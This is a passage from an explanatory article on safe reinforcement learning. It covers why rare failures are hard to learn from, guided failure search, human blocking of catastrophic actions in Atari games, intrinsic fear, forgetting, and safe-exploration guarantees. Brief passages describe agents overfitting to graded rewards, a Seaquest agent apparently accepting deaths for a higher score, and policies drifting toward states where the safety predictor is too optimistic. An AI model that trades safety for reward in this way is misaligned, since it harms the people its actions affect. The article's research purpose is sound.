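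Suppose the robot can fall in twenty equally common ways. At one fall per 100,000 episodes, it would need 7.2 million episodes on average, and about 72 falls, to experience each kind at least once. One example of each would still be very little for a neural network to learn from. Rarer kinds would take longer to appear. A kind that accounts for 1 per cent of falls happens once in 10 million episodes on average, so the robot would need about 30 million episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of experiencing it at least once.

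The large number of safe steps in the log also makes a violation hard to learn from. If an episode lasts 200 steps, only one step in 20 million has a cost. A critic that predicts no danger anywhere would be correct about the immediate cost on 99.999995 per cent of steps, so training on the average error would do little to correct it. Engineers who train image classifiers often handle a rare category by giving its examples more weight or showing them more often. Liu and Feng (2024) say in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that such techniques usually cope with imbalances of less than a thousand to one, whereas the imbalance in safety-critical perception for vehicles often exceeds a million to one.

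### Why a graded signal helps

A yes-or-no cost does not record how close a safe episode came to a fall, whereas the distance to the edge does.

Suppose the robot drives straight at the stairwell and starts braking two metres from the edge, on a floor where it slows by one metre per second every second. It makes three approaches at increasing speed:

| Speed when braking starts | Fall recorded? | Distance left to the edge |
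|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | No | 1.875 m |
| 1.0 m/s | No | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | No | 0.875 m |

The yes-or-no column is consistent with a boundary anywhere above 1.5 m/s. But the distances fit a curve that reaches zero at 2 m/s, so the robot can locate the boundary without falling, provided it assumes the right kind of curve. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero at 2.2 m/s, and a robot that relied on it would treat 2.1 m/s as safe and go over the edge.

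A graded score also makes it easier to search for failures. Corso and colleagues build on the cross-entropy method, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The tester runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by how close they came to failure, and counts the worst ones as failures for now. The tester then samples more from the conditions that produced them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold until the episodes include real failures. In the stairwell room, "failure" might first mean passing within a metre of the edge, then within half a metre, and eventually falling. If each stage were a tenth as likely as the one before, five stages of 1,000 episodes could reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000, while ordinary sampling would need 100,000 episodes on average to produce one fall.

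This biased sampling exaggerates the danger, so the method corrects for it with importance weights. If the sampler makes wet floors ten times as common as they really are, each wet-floor episode counts for one tenth in the final estimate. The method steers towards failures, so it should be run in a simulator. It also needs a graded score of how close each episode came to a fall, because a yes-or-no signal can't be used to rank episodes until one ends in a fall.

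Graded rewards speed up training too, but an agent can learn to improve the grade without getting better at the task. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) studied this in CARLA, a driving simulator that can provide information such as the time left before a collision. Rewards based on this information made learning faster and more stable, but policies trained directly on them often overfitted, relying on features of the training routes and doing poorly elsewhere. Khanzada and Kwon instead used the graded rewards to train a teacher. A second agent learned to predict the environment as the teacher did, but learned its own policy from success and failure alone. On unfamiliar lane-following routes, it succeeded about 23 per cent more often than the teacher, with comparable or better safety. This approach is promising, though the agent still needed success and failure signals to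 learn how to act.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" for the effect of rare events on neural network training. A network learns by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The true gradient is an average over everything that might happen, so the algorithm estimates it from a batch of samples. *Gradient variance* measures how much that estimate changes from batch to batch. When it is high, random differences between batches can push an update in the wrong direction.

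Let $Y_i$ be the contribution of sample $i$ to the gradient for one parameter. Call the events that matter for safety $B$, let $\rho$ be their share of all samples, and let $\mathbb{1}_B$ be 1 for those events and 0 for the rest. Liu and Feng compare two estimates:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbb{1}_B$$

The first uses every sample, while the second sets the contribution of every normal sample to zero. Their result depends on two assumptions. Normal samples must contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so that both estimates have the same correct average, $\mu$. The squared size of a contribution must also be independent of whether the event belongs to $B$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. Then:

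$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2\bigr) = \rho\,n\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu})$$

Dividing by $\rho n$ gives the main result:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

If one sample in a million is informative, using all the data gives at least a million times the variance of using only the informative samples, so the typical error is at least a thousand times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten. Each time informative samples become ten times rarer, the minimum variance ratio rises tenfold.

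The independence assumption leaves out what the network has already learned. Liu and Feng argue that it holds approximately at the start of training, when random initial parameters largely determine the gradients. Later, a network that has learned to predict safe driving may produce small gradients on ordinary steps and a large one at a fall. If normal contributions are typically 1 per cent as large as informative ones, the variance ratio in the same example drops from a million to about a hundred. If normal contributions are zero, as they can be when the gradient depends only on the cost of a fall, the two estimates are identical and filtering the data has no benefit.

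The other assumption can also fail. Liu and Feng illustrate it with simulated traffic trained to behave dangerously around a car under test, where uneventful driving is of little use. But a stairwell robot needs its uneventful steps to learn the way to the door, so it can't discard them from the reward part of its gradient. Liu and Feng say that rarity can cause high variance even if neither assumption holds exactly.

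Even with perfect filtering, informative events would still be hard to obtain. The filtered estimate still starts with $n$ samples from the environment, almost all of them normal. Suppose every informative event contributed equally and every other event contributed nothing. By Corso and colleagues' formula, a gradient estimate with a relative error of 10 per cent would still take about 100 million samples when $\rho$ is one in a million. The theorem describes how much noise normal data can add, which is only part of why learning from rare events takes so much data.

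### Searching for failures with a guide

Uesato and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could find rare failures without a graded score. They trained five simulated humanoid agents to stand, each for close to 300,000 episodes, and counted any episode in which the agent's head dropped below a set height as a catastrophic failure. Each episode started from a different standing pose. After training, the median agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes.

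Random testing, which draws starting poses from the ordinary distribution, needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one failure. It would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which is more than the agent was trained on. A developer who tested the agent for as long as it had trained could easily see no falls and conclude that it never fell.

Their alternative uses a guide, a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting pose. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the guide learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. It also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it can account for how robust each version was. Uesato and colleagues left out the first part of training, when falls were very frequent, and used the last 200,000 episodes.

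The search then draws 10,000 possible poses, runs the agent only from the one that the guide rates most dangerous, and repeats with new poses until the agent falls. Rating a pose takes much less computation than running an episode. The guided search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, ranging from 19 to 56 across the five agents. Training the guide took 70 minutes of computing time, and the median search then took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. On a simulated driving task, the median number of episodes fell from 1,000 to 5.

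The method assumes that earlier and later agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is the product of two parts:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g(x)$ describes how difficult pose $x$ is, and $h(\theta)$ describes how prone agent $\theta$ is to fail. If an early agent fails a thousand times as often as the final one, it produces examples for learning $g$ at a thousand times the rate. The guide can rank the poses correctly even if it is wrong about $h$. But if training removes one kind of failure and introduces another, a search based on the old failures may focus on the wrong poses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would not be enough in that case.

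Rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls during training found falls much faster than random testing for most agents, with a median of about 10,000 episodes. However, one humanoid agent had learned to handle the poses on which it had failed before, so none of them caused a fall, although it still fell from others.

The guided method's advantage over random sampling was smaller for estimating the probability of failure than for finding a single failure. To get within a factor of three of the true probability with 95 per cent reliability, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes and random sampling needed 510,000, a 34-fold improvement compared with about 3,100-fold for the search. An estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first one. If the guide rates a whole class of dangerous poses as safe, a limited test will often underestimate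 the risk.

These results are strong evidence about testing, because Uesato and colleagues checked the humanoid's true failure rate with 20 million random episodes. The results are less encouraging for safe exploration. The guide found a fall in 33 episodes because it had learned from earlier agents' falls, which were harmless only because they happened in a simulator.

### Training on near misses

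Uesato and colleagues also trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut its failure rate roughly twentyfold. Later work on vehicles extends this idea by concentrating training on the moments that matter for safety.

In a 2022 draft of their paper, Liu and Feng explained why those moments should include near misses as well as crashes. A crash shows the network what to avoid, while a near miss can also show it how to avoid a crash, and the network needs both kinds of information to calculate its gradient accurately. They added that the early part of a crash recording may contain no useful information, because the danger has not yet begun.

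The draft's description of self-driving cars as significantly less safe than human drivers is out of date. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), a news release about a study the university led, describes them as safer than people in most routine driving, although it gives no crash figures. It presents dangerous moments as the remaining difficulty.

Safety-critical events are still nearly absent from the widely used driving datasets, according to *RCG* (2025). *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that crashes and severe near-crashes make up a very small proportion of the data even in collections covering tens of millions of miles. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue that incident-free driving provides little guidance near the safety boundary, so their system looks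 up similar situations in driving logs and real crash reports before it chooses an action. In their test, the share of preferred actions that it identified rose from 24 to 53 per cent.

*Dense reinforcement learning* removes the uneventful steps from training. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies it to the simulated traffic used to test a car. The algorithm starts episodes in critical states, deletes the uncritical states from each recorded sequence, joins the rest, and then passes the crash signal back along the shortened sequence. In the stairwell room, a 200-step episode might shrink to the five steps nearest the edge, so the signal from a fall would pass back through far fewer steps.

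To do this, the algorithm must recognise critical states before it has finished learning about crashes. The 2024 method averages several existing estimates of danger and treats any state with a value above zero as critical. A black-box agent starts without such estimates, so if it relied on its own untrained critic, it might delete the steps that lead to a fall.

The Michigan study combines crashes with near misses, which are about a thousand times as common in simulated testing. At that ratio, 300,000 stairwell episodes with about three falls would also contain about 3,000 near misses. The university reports a 90 per cent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance at its test track, but the release does not give the baseline or explain how the researchers measured safety, so the figure is hard to compare with other results. The release also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training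 fixes one weakness and another later appears.

A more aggressive approach is to train an adversary to create the dangerous moments. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the adversary a limited number of attacks, so it has to choose the moments when interference is most likely to cause a collision. They argue that this is more realistic than constant interference because real dangers are also sparse. The driving agent learns to balance safety against efficiency under these attacks, but the limit leaves it with few dangerous examples to learn from.

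## Why does the problem persist as the agent becomes safer?

The calculations so far held the fall rate fixed, but training is meant to lower it. As the stairwell robot improves, its safety critic has fewer falls to learn from. Suppose the robot's log keeps only the latest million steps, or 5,000 episodes. At one fall per 100 episodes, the log contains about 50 falls. At one per 1,000 it contains about five, and at one per 100,000 it has a 95 per cent chance of containing none. A critic that trains only on a log without falls may go back to predicting no danger anywhere.

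Meanwhile, the robot's behaviour changes. Early in training it may drift towards the stairs slowly and at odd angles, but once skilled it passes them at full speed. If the critic learned from slow approaches, its predictions for fast ones are unreliable. This would matter less if the policy were safe and stayed fixed, but it keeps changing throughout training, and some changes may make it worse.

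Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) describe this feedback in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, their work on four-legged robots. They argue that as unsafe events become rarer, safe samples make up more of the predictor's training data. The predictor may then overfit to the current stage of training, forget earlier kinds of failure and generalise worse to new conditions.

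### Human oversight of three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early experiment that tried to collect examples of danger without letting any harm happen. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, the researchers used the record of blocked and permitted actions to train a classifier called the Blocker. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

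Nobody minds if an agent loses a life in a video game, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

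Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so preventing all of them in two games is impressive. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, but agents still died about 100 times per million frames. Blocking did not seem to slow learning in any of the games.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A learned safety predictor can therefore keep working when the agent behaves very differently, if the danger depends on something as simple as the height of a paddle. All three catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because the agent could avoid them by changing course at the last moment. A person overseeing a stairwell robot that needs two metres to stop would have to intervene much earlier.

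### The cost of waiting for mistakes

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time $C$ that their method needs with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{human} \times \rho \times N_{cat}$$

Here $t_{human}$ is the time a person takes to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{cat}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. Catastrophes include attempts that the person blocks. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

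After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this safe, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous labelling. Labelling time rises in proportion to the rarity of the danger, as test length does in the $3/p$ calculation. For a stairwell robot that attempts one fall in 20 million steps, collecting 120 examples at the same speed would take 61 years.

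Improving the agent's sample efficiency can therefore increase the time a person spends labelling, because an agent that learns from fewer interactions may stop attempting catastrophes before the person has labelled enough of them. Suppose a faster learner attempted catastrophes at the original rate in Pong, but became careful after 2,000 observations. The person would have about 12 examples by then. The other 108 examples needed would arrive at a rate of one per 100,000 observations, and labelling all the observations in between would take 100 days.

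However, faster learning can also shorten the period of human oversight, because the agent reaches the later dangers sooner. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing them would take at least a year.

They therefore suggested using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that they attempt many catastrophic actions while a person is there to block them. Another suggestion was to call the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. This would save a lot of the person's time, but the rule for calling them would have to detect every new danger, which is close to the original problem.

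### When the agent leaves familiar states

A short test would have missed the first Road Runner classifier's failure. Deaths were very rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had started moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it died. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the classifier failed because this position looked different from the others on the screen. A mismatch between the data a predictor learned from and the data it later judges is called *distribution shift*.

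Under their method, the person hands over to the classifier once it performs well on held-out labelled examples. But those examples come from the same early period as the training data, so a good score is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in states the agent reaches millions of frames later. The researchers suggested bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. By then the agent may rarely attempt a catastrophe, so each new example would take longer to collect than the early ones did.

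Labeling errors may have contributed to the problem, along with distribution shift. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the classifier's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which means that much of the final improvement came from cleaner labels.

Learning can also push the agent towards states where the predictor is too optimistic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens even when the predictor's errors are random. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and the predictor's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. At least one estimate will be 0.05 three times out of four, so if the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will average 0.075,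 although the true risk is still 0.10. The predictor then uses these low estimates to update its predictions for earlier states, so the error can spread.

To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by two existing methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method with a PID controller, with the same policy's average cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low during training in several environments. This comparison is useful because it measures the prediction error directly, whereas most comparisons report only the resulting violations.

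One way to reduce the mismatch is to collect data outside the task policy's usual behaviour. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a backup policy that chooses the actions with the lowest predicted harm, and lets it control the robot for part of some training runs. The safety critic can then learn from states and actions that the task policy would rarely produce. In simulation, a humanoid that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without the safety filter. Zhang and colleagues describe the critic's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

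### Forgetting dangers

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty could teach an agent to avoid catastrophes after causing a few, which would make a permanent overseer unnecessary. Their agents received the penalty, but nobody blocked them after the initial human phase. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the best score an agent could achieve, so entering the forbidden zone was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but in all three games the rate did not appear to be approaching zero.

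To find out why, the researchers counted how often a blocked Pong agent *tried* to enter the zone after it had mastered the game. They varied whether the agent chose its actions partly at random and whether its network was still learning:

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Partly random | Off | 0.003 |
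| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

When the researchers removed the randomness but let learning continue, the measured rate went up. It fell only when they switched learning off. While the network was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. The agent avoided the zone until it had almost no recent experience of the penalty, then drifted back and had to learn again. Freezing the network prevents this but also ends training.

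*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) studies the same problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the total future reward of each action. A DQN usually trains on a log of limited size, so catastrophes eventually drop out of it. Keeping every experience would not solve the problem, because the dangerous states would become a tiny share of the log. A DQN can forget these states because the same parameters affect its predictions for many states, so training on safe states can change its predictions for dangerous ones. An agent that stored each state's value separately in a table would not forget in this way.

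Their simplest test was a game in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Higher positions earn more reward, but going over the edge is a catastrophe. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN learned this quickly and avoided the edge for a while, but with more training it collapsed to always moving right.

### Keeping a store of dangers

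The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is near. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a danger store. Earlier states, and those from uneventful periods, go into a safe store. The second network always trains on half danger states and half safe ones, however rare catastrophes have become. Its prediction $F(s')$, a probability between 0 and 1, then lowers the value that the DQN learns for an action. Leaving out the discount factor, the target is:

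$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the DQN's estimate of future reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty now applies on the approach to a catastrophe as well as at the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$.

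On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the result depended on how many states the algorithm stored before each failure. With a short window, some agents received a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues stored 20 states. Training the ordinary DQN more often on its past catastrophes, without the second network, brought no improvement. The early warning therefore seems to matter as well as the memory of them.

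Intrinsic fear increased reward in all three Atari games tested. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but the catastrophe rate in Seaquest stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the Seaquest agent had found a policy that accepted deaths in return for a higher score, which would mean that an agent can remember a danger and still take the risk when the reward is large enough.

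Recent methods still use separate stores. *FAITH* keeps old unsafe and near-boundary experiences in a large log to limit forgetting. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe experiences separately and draw a fixed share of each training batch from both. In simulation, a four-legged robot trained with their method handled pushes and uneven ground better than robots trained with two comparison methods. However, their ablation study varied how far ahead the critic predicts, so it does not show how much the unsafe store contributed. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares real mice with simulated agents avoiding a predator, tests different mixes directly and finds that agents performed best when half of each training batch was negative experiences, the same share Lipton and colleagues had used.

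MICE, a method from Gao and colleagues, uses a shorter memory. It stores unsafe states from the previous round of training and adds a cost to any state that resembles them. It reduced violations in simulated navigation and running tasks, and its cost predictions were closer to the true values. Recent examples match the current policy well, but dangers that the agent has avoided for a long time drop out of the store, so MICE offers less protection if the policy later drifts back toward them.

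A shield can prevent an agent from repeating the exact same mistake. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) records every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and forbids the agent to choose it again. In a grid world where most episodes were harmless but some squares occasionally contained lava, the shielded agent never repeated a mistake, while every comparison algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, because each agent could avoid mistakes the others had already made.

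This guarantee holds only if the agent meets exactly the same state again, which rarely happens outside a small grid, as Bethell and colleagues found with a similar lookup shield. The table must also contain the action that made the catastrophe unavoidable, which may come well before the last action before it. Shperberg and colleagues avoided this difficulty by labelling each catastrophic action for the agent. They suggest combining the table with a neural network that could generalise to similar mistakes, though the network could again miss some. Even with a perfect table, the agent would still make each new kind of mistake once.

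### Forgetting when conditions change

Old dangers can also return because the environment changes. A stairwell robot may spend months on dry floors and then encounter a wet one again, after its critic has lost what it learned about skidding. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under such changes. Two simulated robots had to run below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs every million steps. A robotic arm had to perform a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

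Existing methods generally failed to avoid forgetting while staying within the safety limits. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found a similar conflict. Agents trained with CPO forgot more than agents that combined PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. But that combination has no safety constraint. A modified version, Safe EWC, still reduced forgetting.

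These experiments are harder than training on a single task because the robot's body or task changes abruptly, although Coursey and colleagues make them easier by telling the agent when each change happens and limiting only its average cost. The experiments therefore do not measure how often an agent forgets a danger in an unchanging room, but they are good evidence that forgetting remains a problem for robots that must keep learning after conditions change. Coursey and colleagues also tested Safe EWC and a related method of their own, and found that such techniques only partly resolved the conflict.

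## Can an agent learn without a single violation?

Most of the safety predictors described so far learned from violations or from attempted violations that a person blocked. A better algorithm might need fewer of these examples, but whether it could learn without any depends on what the agent knows before it starts.

### Two rooms with the same history

Suppose part of the stairwell is covered by a metal grate that the robot has never driven on. The robot has reached the door a million times by driving along the wall, earning 0.8 each time. The route over the grate would earn 1 if the grate holds. It holds in one room, but in a second, otherwise identical room, it gives way and the fall wrecks the robot.

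Let $q$ be the probability that the learning algorithm ever sends the robot over the grate in the first room. Both rooms produce the same log until that happens, so the algorithm behaves identically in both, and $q$ applies to the second room too. The algorithm wrecks the robot in the second room with probability $q$ and misses the best route in the first with probability at least $1-q$, so these probabilities add up to at least 1. If the risk of a wreck in the second room is below 1 per cent, the chance of missing the best route in the first is above 99 per cent. An algorithm that is sure to find the best route in the first room is also sure to wreck the robot in the second.

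More trips along the wall don't help, because they are equally likely in both rooms. If an engineer believes beforehand that one such grate in a thousand gives way, the estimate should still be one in a thousand after another million trips. That belief is prior knowledge, which a pure trial-and-error learner doesn't have.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". Vignola and colleagues likewise describe safety without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. An agent that knows nothing can't know that retreating to the wall is safe, since its first move along the wall is also untried.

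### Assumptions that escape the argument

Researchers escape the argument by assuming something that distinguishes the two rooms, or that makes the disaster affordable. Five assumptions are common, and each can turn out to be false:

| Assumption | What it means for the stairwell robot | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting policy | The route along the wall is safe | Someone leaves a box on the route |
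| Smoothness | A position close to a safe one is almost as safe | The floor ends abruptly |
| Bounded model error | The real braking distance is within 0.4 metres of the prediction | The floor is wet |
| Recoverable mistakes | After a fall, the robot starts again undamaged | The fall wrecks the robot |
| Supervisor | A person knows whether the grate will hold | The person is wrong or absent |

A safe starting policy alone does not let the robot try anything new. It corresponds to $q = 0$, with no wrecks and a reward of 0.8 forever. Researchers therefore combine it with other assumptions. Plaut and colleagues point out that two earlier algorithms with safety guarantees required regular resets, a cost signal that the agent could observe, and a starting policy that met the limit by a margin.

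Vignola and colleagues combine a safe start with a bounded model error. They assume a rough initial model of how the robot moves and a known limit on how wrong it can be. They then require at least one policy $\pi$ that stays below the cost budget under every possible version of the dynamics $f$ within that limit:

$$J_c(\pi, f) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } f \text{ within the error limit}$$

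The margin $\Delta$ must be greater than zero. If the model predicts that the robot stops within 1 metre, and the error is at most 0.4 metres, a policy that starts braking 1.5 metres from the edge is safe for any error within that limit. Braking at 1.2 metres would save time, but the robot may do so only after further data has reduced the possible error. The initial model can come from past data or a simulator, but neither automatically provides a trustworthy error limit, so someone must still supply one.

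Much of learning theory depends on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable, so the assumption is easy to overlook. According to Plaut and colleagues, theoretical work on reinforcement learning usually assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent is reset after each episode. With resets, the robot in the second room falls through the grate once, starts again and avoids the grate. Resets are reasonable in a simulator, but they limit the harm violations do instead of preventing them.

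### Being able to return

An action can be harmless when the agent takes it but leave the agent without a known safe way out. Suppose a robot can roll down a shallow step onto a flat landing but can't climb back up. The landing is safe, but the robot hasn't tried any other way off it, so it must either stay there or risk a violation.

Moldovan and Abbeel addressed this in 2012 by requiring that an exploring agent always be able to return. Their approach was Bayesian, so the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it from experience. Plaut and colleagues note that Bayesian methods in general need an initial distribution that includes the true environment, or something close to it, and that the updates can be too hard to compute when the environment is complex.

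Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, build the return requirement into the set of states that their agent may enter. At step $t$, a state $s$ belongs to the permitted set $\mathcal{X}_t$ if it passes three tests:

$$s \in S_t, \qquad s \in R_{reach}(\mathcal{X}_{t-1}), \qquad s \in \bar{R}_{ret}(S_t, \mathcal{X}_{t-1})$$

The set $S_t$ consists of the states that the agent's measurements certify as safe. The second test requires that the agent can reach $s$ in one step from the previous permitted set. The third requires that the agent can return to that set by a route of any length that passes only through certified states. The landing passes the first two tests but fails the third, unless a ramp leads back to the known floor and the agent has certified every position on the ramp.

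Requiring the robot to be able to return can also prevent it from finishing its task. If the door would lock behind it, the robot can't go through unless a designer has declared the far side safe in advance.

### A guarantee for every step

Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, gives every state a safety score $g(s)$, which must be at least a threshold $h$. The agent does not know the scores beforehand. They prove that

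$$\Pr\bigl[\,g(s_t) \ge h \ \text{ for every step } t\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost. With $\delta = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments, the agent has at least a 95 per cent chance of never entering an unsafe state, during exploration or afterwards.

The assumptions are also strong. The number of states is finite, and the agent knows exactly where each action will take it. It starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe. In each state it visits, it measures the reward and the safety score with noise that averages zero and rarely produces large errors. Both quantities are Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$, so neither can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance.

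The Lipschitz assumption lets the agent certify states that it has not visited. From its measurements it calculates a cautious lower estimate $l_t(s')$ of the score at a permitted state $s'$, then certifies any state $s$ that satisfies

$$l_t(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the lower estimate is 0.8 and $L$ is 0.2 per metre. Every position within 1.5 metres is then safe. The proof starts from safe states and repeats this step, certifying each new state from one already known to be safe. But if the score can actually change by 0.4 per metre, it could be as low as 0.2 at the edge of the certified area, and the guarantee no longer holds.

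The method therefore depends on a graded score. If the score were 1 for safe cells of a grid and 0 for unsafe ones, $L$ would have to be at least 1 per cell wherever safe and unsafe cells meet. The agent could then not certify even the cells next to its starting area as safe, so it would never leave that area.

CoLSafe-MDP first explores the states where safety is most uncertain and from which the permitted set might grow. Once the uncertainty is low enough, it pursues reward. Its estimate at each state is a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes constant computing time to update. Earlier methods used Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their faster method is less sample-efficient because it expands the permitted set more cautiously.

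They tested the algorithm on a 40 by 40 grid map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one. They report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure can't be a count of cells. They also reused the value of $L$ from a randomly generated grid instead of deriving it from the terrain. The proof therefore supports the method better than this test does, provided its assumptions hold.

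### How many samples a constrained problem needs

Another body of theory asks how much data an agent needs to find a good policy in a constrained Markov decision process. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study two versions of the problem. In the relaxed version, the final policy may exceed the cost budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$. In the strict version, it must stay within the budget. In both, its reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

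$$N_{relaxed} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad N_{strict} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The relaxed problem needs no more data, up to those factors, than learning with no constraint at all. The strict problem also depends on the safety margin $\zeta$, known as the Slater constant. Vaswani and colleagues write the constraint as a second reward that must exceed a threshold, but in terms of cost the margin is

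$$\zeta = d - \min_{\pi} J_c(\pi)$$

$\zeta$ is how far below the budget the safest possible policy can stay. The strict bound is $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times the relaxed one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, total discounted cost can reach 100. If $\zeta = 10$, the strict problem then needs about 100 times as many samples as the relaxed one.

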